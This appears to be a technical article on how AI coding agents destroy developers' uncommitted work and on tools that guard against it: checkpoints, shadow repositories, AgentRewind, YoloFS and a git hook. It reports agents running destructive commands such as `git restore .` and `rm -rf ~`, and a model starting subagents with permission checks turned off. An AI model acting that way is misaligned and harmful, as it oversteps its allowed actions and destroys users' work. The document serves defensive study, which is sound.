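Both models chose a destructive action less than half the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that such behaviour is abnormal, since even the same lead-up usually produced something else. That seems right, but the rate is easy to misread, because the sessions were not a random sample. A model is more likely to do damage in a tempting situation, so tempting situations are overrepresented among the sessions that ended in damage. If p is the chance of a destructive action in a given situation, replaying a model's own sessions gives an expected rate of

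E[p²] / E[p],

which has the same form as the formula for the age of uncommitted work, and for the same reason.

Suppose a model faces 10,000 ordinary situations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a destructive action, and 50 high-risk ones, each with a 40% chance. It will do damage in about 10 of the ordinary situations and 20 of the high-risk ones, or 0.3% of all situations. Replaying those 30 situations should produce about 8 destructive actions (10 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.4), a rate of 27%. If every situation had been equally dangerous, the replay rate would also have been 0.3%. A much higher rate on replay therefore shows that the danger is concentrated in certain situations, and a dirty working tree may well be one of them.

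The method also checks only one step, so a model that ran `git status` and then deleted the files on its next turn would have passed.

In a separate test, Anthropic started models partway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to ask. As in OpenAI's combined measure, a model could fail by doing damage or by giving up too easily. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5% of the time, both the lowest rates among the models tested. Another model simulated the results of every command, so the test measured judgement more than skill with a real shell.

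Anthropic's later results are less specific. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 also deleted Guillemot's home directory, though because of a reused variable name rather than a decision to take a risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, doesn't list a repeat of the replay test among its contents. It describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but internal monitoring still caught very rare cases of the model starting subagents with their permission checks turned off.

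### When uncommitted edits provoke the command

OpenAI's finding matters for any estimate of how often agents destroy work. Multiplying the number of destructive commands by the share of sessions with uncommitted edits gives the number of commands that hit uncommitted work only if agents run such commands equally often with and without uncommitted edits.

In an example with invented numbers, 3,000 of 10,000 sessions have uncommitted edits by the user. The agent runs `git restore .` without being asked in 4 of every 1,000 of those sessions and 1 of every 1,000 of the others.

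| Sessions | Number | Commands per 1,000 sessions | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| With uncommitted edits | 3,000 | 4 | 12 |
| Without | 7,000 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.9 | 19 |

Of the 19 commands, 12 destroy edits, so the chance that edits are present when the command runs is 63%. The loss-frequency formula should use this figure instead of 30%, which would give only 5.7 commands that destroy edits.

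More generally, if p is the share of sessions with uncommitted edits and r is how many times more likely the command is in those sessions, the simple multiplication gives a result that is too low by a factor of

r / (p × r + 1 − p).

| Share of sessions with uncommitted edits | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

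The error is largest for developers who usually commit before they start the agent. The few sessions in which they forget are the most likely to go wrong, though these developers may think they are almost never at risk.

The multiplication could also overestimate the losses. If training and instructions made an agent more careful around a user's edits than elsewhere, r would be below 1. OpenAI's published scores can't show whether this is true of any model, because they cover only tasks with planted edits. Running the same tasks without those edits and counting the destructive commands in both sets would give an estimate of r.

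If r is above 1, uncommitted work is part of the cause as well as an enabling condition. In the example, if developers committed more often and only 1,000 sessions had uncommitted edits, there would be 13 commands instead of 19, and 4 of them would destroy edits instead of 12. The simple multiplication would give a fall from 5.7 to 1.9, which is less than half the actual reduction of 8.

However, a commit at the start of a session may not bring all of that benefit. In OpenAI's finding, the model came across the edits during its work, and a developer who keeps typing in the same folder after committing will soon produce more of them. Giving the agent its own working tree avoids this, because the developer's edits then don't appear in the agent's files.

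## Tools that save a copy before the agent acts

A copy made before the agent acts can restore a developer's edits if the agent deletes or overwrites them. Most harnesses now make such copies, usually called checkpoints, but they differ widely in which files they copy and when. Most also keep the copies in the home directory, where `rm -rf ~` deletes them along with the originals.

### Automatic commits and checkpoints

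Aider, an open-source harness, saves work in ordinary git commits. By default it commits each of its edits, and if a file it is about to edit already has uncommitted changes, it commits those first, so the developer's work and the model's are in separate commits. In a folder without a repository, Aider offers to create one. It saves only the files it is about to edit, so if the developer of the weather program asked it to change `app.py`, their two hours of rewriting in `report.py` would stay uncommitted.

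According to Anthropic, Claude Code makes a checkpoint at every prompt by default. It keeps the file copies for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and, by default, deletes them after about 30 days. But a checkpoint includes only files that Claude has changed with its editing tools. It doesn't track changes made by shell commands or, in most cases, by subagents. Restoring also skips symbolic links and hard links (extra names for the same file).

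Claude Code can undo a shell command's damage to a file if it had already changed that file with an editing tool. Anthropic explains this in its guide to the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, in which developers have to turn on checkpoints themselves. If Claude corrects one word in `report.py` at 2:00 and runs `git restore .` at 2:30, the copy saved before the correction still contains the two hours of uncommitted rewriting. If Claude had only read the file, there would be no copy. I doubt many users know that recovering their work can depend on whether Claude had edited the file first.

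Cursor also saves checkpoints automatically before its agent makes significant changes, and keeps them on the developer's machine, separately from git. They are meant for undoing the agent's own edits and may not reverse the effects of a terminal command. The user who lost bibliography entries to a `git restore` couldn't find them in Cursor's history.

Gemini CLI copies more, but only if the user turns the feature on. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, the harness takes a snapshot of the project's files, including untracked files but not ignored ones, when the user approves an edit by one of its file tools. It stores the snapshot in a shadow repository, a second git repository in `~/.gemini/history`. Shell commands don't trigger a snapshot, though the user can return to an earlier one. Gupta lost his files to a shell command, so the feature would have helped him only if the agent had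 edited a file earlier in the session.

Restoring a snapshot reverts every file in the project, not just those the agent changed. Developers lose any edits they have made since the snapshot unless they commit them before restoring it.

Gemini CLI stopped serving Google's consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. It still works with paid API keys, but Google is moving other users to Antigravity CLI (Google, *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*, 2026).

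| Harness | On by default? | When it makes the copy | Where it keeps it | Undoes shell commands? | Untracked files? | Files outside the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | yes | before and after its own edits | the project's `.git` | only back to the last commit | once Aider adds them to git | no |
| Claude Code | yes | at each prompt | `~/.claude` | only in files it has also edited | if it edits them | apparently, if it edits them |
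| Cursor | yes | before significant changes | its local data folder | not reliably | if it edits them | unclear |
| Gemini CLI | no | when the user approves an edit | `~/.gemini` | back to the last snapshot | yes, except ignored files | no |

Codex relies more on the project already being in git. In a folder without version control, it recommends starting in read-only mode, and `codex exec`, which runs a task without a conversation, won't start there unless the user adds `--skip-git-repo-check`. This is a sensible precaution, but it checks only that a repository exists, so a folder where somebody has just run `git init` passes even though git has no copy of the files in it.

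The default Codex sandbox also makes `.git` read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A hard reset writes to the index, which is inside `.git`, so it fails unless the user or the automatic reviewer lets it run outside the sandbox.

Codex has also had an undo feature. Its source code includes *codex-git* (2025), which contains functions for creating and restoring "ghost commits", snapshots of the working tree. In December 2025, OpenAI fixed a bug in which `/undo` interfered destructively with staged changes. It is unclear whether current versions still make these snapshots.

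### OPENDEV: a log of edits and a shadow repository

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, a harness with two ways of undoing changes. The simpler one is an operation log, where OPENDEV records a file's path and previous contents whenever the agent creates, changes or deletes the file with its own tools. Undoing reverses the latest recorded operation.

OPENDEV's undo command works from a list in memory that holds 50 operations. If the agent edits 60 files, the first 10 edits drop off the list. OPENDEV also writes the records to a file on disk, but carries on if the write fails. The paper defends the limit by saying that users rarely undo more than the last dozen or so operations. That is plausible for small mistakes, but less so for a developer who discovers at the end of a long session that the whole approach was wrong.

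The log doesn't record `rm` or `git reset --hard`, because they run in the shell. To cover these commands, OPENDEV keeps a shadow repository in `~/.opendev`. At every step that modifies files, it runs `git add .` and `git write-tree`, which store the state of the project without making a commit. To undo a step, it compares the current files with the stored state and restores the ones that differ.

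These snapshots don't make all filesystem changes reversible, contrary to the paper's claim. The shadow repository follows the project's `.gitignore`, so it has no copy of `.env`, and it doesn't cover anything outside the project. A scheduled cleanup also removes unreferenced objects after seven days.

### AgentRewind: going back with a note

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back, whereas the harnesses above leave that to the user. After each model response or tool call, the system commits the workspace to a separate repository outside it. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note.

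The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it had to continue from wherever it was, 78.0% when it could start over with notes from earlier attempts, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the improvement over continuing was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

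In one task, the agent had to catalogue image files, including six deliberately malformed ones, without changing them. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which replaced the six files with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent later made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the mistake and used the right setting.

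Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding at all. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 43.9%, presumably because its context no longer included changes that were still on the disk. Claude Code's rewind menu also lets users restore the conversation alone, which may cause the same problem.

These results are little evidence of how well such tools would protect a developer's own edits. In the tests, a checking program reported the first requirement the agent hadn't met, so the agent had a reason to go back. If an agent deleted `notes.md`, no check would fail, and the agent might never notice.

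AgentRewind also leaves a `.git` folder at the root of the workspace untouched. If an agent in the weather project ran `git reset --hard` to return to last week's commit, a rewind would bring back `parser.py` and the new text of `report.py`, but the branch would still point to the old commit. If nothing else has moved the branch since, `git reset ORIG_HEAD`, without `--hard`, puts it back without changing the files. Only 2 of the 82 tasks had a repository at the root, where most developers have theirs, and 76 had no repository.

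### YoloFS: a deletion that waits for the user

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built alongside their study of public reports, sits between the agent and the disk. It records a deletion without carrying it out, so it doesn't need to copy the file first. The table shows what happens when a cleanup script runs `rm report.py`.

| Event | What YoloFS does | What the agent sees | `report.py` on the real disk |
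|---|---|---|---|
| The script runs `rm report.py` | marks the path as absent and adds the deletion to a journal | no file | unchanged |
| The script ends | marks a snapshot in the journal and lists the script's changes | no file, and a notice that it was deleted | unchanged |
| The agent goes back to the previous snapshot | rebuilds its record of changes without the deletion | the file again | unchanged |
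| Or the agent carries on, and the user reviews the session | lists the deletion among the session's changes | no file | deleted only if the user accepts |

Zhong and colleagues call the first part staging, which is unrelated to git's staging area. When an agent edits a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the edit there. The agent can't accept its own changes. If it edits the file again after a snapshot, YoloFS makes another copy, so the earlier version remains available. Going back to a snapshot doesn't erase the journal, and an agent that goes back by mistake can return to the later state.

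Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents notice damage by writing 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks. When YoloFS showed it a list of changed files after each command, it recognised and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11.

In the other three cases, the agent treated the damage as a normal part of the job. One installation script overwrote `.env` with default settings, and the agent considered this safe. The original files were still on the disk, but a user would have had to spot the problem in the final review. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out more than it would among hundreds of changed files.

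On 112 routine file operations, Claude Code succeeded in 99% of cases with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it had to wait for the user 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Codex did equally well without YoloFS, with 100% success and 0.4 interruptions. The interruption counts include only the points where the agent couldn't continue without the user, so they leave out the final review, which may take longer than answering a prompt.

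If the developer edits `report.py` while the agent's version is waiting, accepting the agent's changes installs the agent's version at that path. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts for other tools to resolve. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar system that compares the file as it was when the agent started, the developer's current version and the agent's version. In Zhao's tests, the system kept all edits to separate parts of a file and detected all ten conflicts in which two agents had changed the same lines.

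YoloFS currently runs only on Linux. Several of the people who lost home directories were using Macs.

### No git hook runs before a reset

Git has no hook that runs before `git reset`, although some guides recommend using one to save uncommitted work. It does run hooks before a commit, a push or a rebase. The closest hook for a reset is `reference-transaction`, which can stop a branch from moving, but a hard reset has already overwritten the files by then. An alias for `reset` doesn't help either, because git ignores aliases with the same name as one of its main commands.

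The harness is a better place for a hook. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI can all run a script before each tool call, and two lines are enough to save the edits to tracked files:

```
id=$(git stash create)
if [ -n "$id" ]; then git update-ref "refs/snapshots/$(date +%s)" "$id"; fi
```

`git stash create` stores the edits as a commit but, unlike an ordinary stash, leaves them in the working tree. The second line gives the commit a name so git's cleanup won't delete it. The developer can later get a file back with `git restore --source` and that name.

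Such a hook runs before every command, so it doesn't have to recognise dangerous ones. In the weather project, it would save the edits to `config.py` and `report.py` but not `notes.md` or `.env`. An average session in *SWE-chat* had about 50 shell commands, so the developer would need to delete old snapshots now and then.

*Tracybot* (2026) uses hidden commits in a similar way, to record which prompt produced which code. It saves the developer's tracked files just before each agent edit and keeps the snapshots out of the branch history.

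### What the usual advice protects, and what it costs

A separate working tree for the agent protects the developer's uncommitted edits from `git restore .`, `git reset --hard` and scripts that stay in the agent's own folder. It doesn't protect the history or the stashes, because all the trees share them. An agent that runs `git stash clear` in its own tree deletes the developer's stashes too. A separate clone avoids both problems.

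A new tree doesn't contain ignored files, so the developer has to copy `.env` and usually install the project's packages again. If the packages take up 1 gigabyte, four agents need 4 gigabytes. Some file systems offer copy-on-write, in which a copied file takes up almost no extra space until one of the copies changes. Zhao's system uses it to give each agent its own copy of the project, but skips `.git` and large folders of packages or build products. On a Mac, anyone can use the same feature to copy the whole project before a session:

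```
cp -cR ~/projects/weather /Users/Shared/weather-before
```

This copies everything in the project, including `.git`, `notes.md` and `.env`, to a place outside the home directory. Zhao's measurements suggest that copying 1,000 files takes about a tenth of a second. The copy is still on the same disk, and other accounts on the Mac may be able to read it.

Frequent commits protect against the same git commands and scripts, as long as `.git` is not deleted. They clutter the history with entries like "before prompt 14", which is the usual complaint, but this is a minor problem because a developer can make them on a private branch and later combine them into one commit with `git merge --squash`.

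A more serious problem is that an automatic commit may include a secret. `.gitignore` only excludes names that somebody has listed, so `git add -A` will add a new file called `keys.txt` if nobody has listed it. If the developer then pushes the commit, anyone with access to the remote can read the keys. Deleting the file in the next commit doesn't remove it from the history, so the safe response is to replace the keys.

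Removing the secret from the history can destroy other work, because the last step deletes the objects that no branch points to, and these may include lost commits that somebody could still have recovered. In one task in Zhuang and colleagues' benchmark, the agent has to remove leaked passwords and also rescue coworkers' commits from deleted branches. If it removes the passwords first, the commits are permanently lost.

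Tracybot reduces the risk by sharing only the snapshots of files that the developer has committed, so a push doesn't back up the uncommitted ones. Checkpoints involve a similar trade-off. Claude Code stores its session logs as plain text, including any password the agent has read. Anthropic suggests a shorter retention period to limit the exposure, but the same setting controls how long the file copies last.

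Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, warns users that checkpoints can also take up a lot of space. If a program rewrites a 2-gigabyte data file that isn't ignored before each of ten snapshots, the shadow repository could grow by as much as 20 gigabytes.

A backup on another machine or disk covers files that a push leaves out, but a nightly backup doesn't contain work done since it last ran. A folder that syncs to the cloud is more current, but it also syncs deletions and overwrites, so it helps only if the service keeps old versions. A faulty script may also be able to delete or overwrite a backup on a disk that stays connected.

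### Three commands at 2.10

At 2.00, the developer of the weather program asks an agent to improve `app.py`, and at 2.05 the agent edits it with its editing tool. At 2.10 the agent runs one of three things: `git reset --hard`, a script that empties all six files, or `rm -rf ~`. The table shows which project files the developer would lose with each protection alone. "Unpushed work" means `parser.py`, `notes.md`, `.env` and the new edits to `config.py` and `report.py`.

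| Protection | `git reset --hard` | Script that empties the six files | `rm -rf ~` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git alone | edit to `report.py` | edit to `report.py`, `notes.md`, `.env` | unpushed work |
| Aider, Claude Code or Cursor | edit to `report.py` | edit to `report.py`, `notes.md`, `.env` | unpushed work |
| Codex's default sandbox | nothing, unless someone approves the command | edit to `report.py`, `notes.md`, `.env` | edit to `report.py`, `notes.md`, `.env` |
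| The two-line hook | nothing | `notes.md`, `.env` | unpushed work |
| Gemini CLI with checkpoints on, or OPENDEV | nothing | `.env` | unpushed work |
| AgentRewind | nothing | `.env` | unpushed work, if its repository is in the home directory |
| Agent in a separate working tree | nothing | nothing | unpushed work |
| Commit of everything but `.env` at 2.00, then a push | nothing | `.env` | `.env` |
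| Last night's backup on another machine | today's edit to `report.py` | today's edits to `report.py` and `notes.md` | everything written today |
| YoloFS | nothing, if the user rejects the change | nothing, if the user rejects the change | nothing, if the user rejects the change |

The three harnesses that save copies by default do no better here than git alone, because the agent had edited only `app.py`. If the request had been about `report.py`, Aider or Claude Code would have protected the two hours of work from both the reset and the script, and Cursor probably would have too.

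Committing and pushing at 2.00 does almost as well as YoloFS and works on any computer. The only file it leaves exposed is `.env`, which the developer wrote months ago, so last night's backup has it. The push and the backup still don't cover anything the developer types between 2.00 and 2.10. The hook would save most of that work from the reset or the script, but the work would be lost if the agent deleted the home directory.
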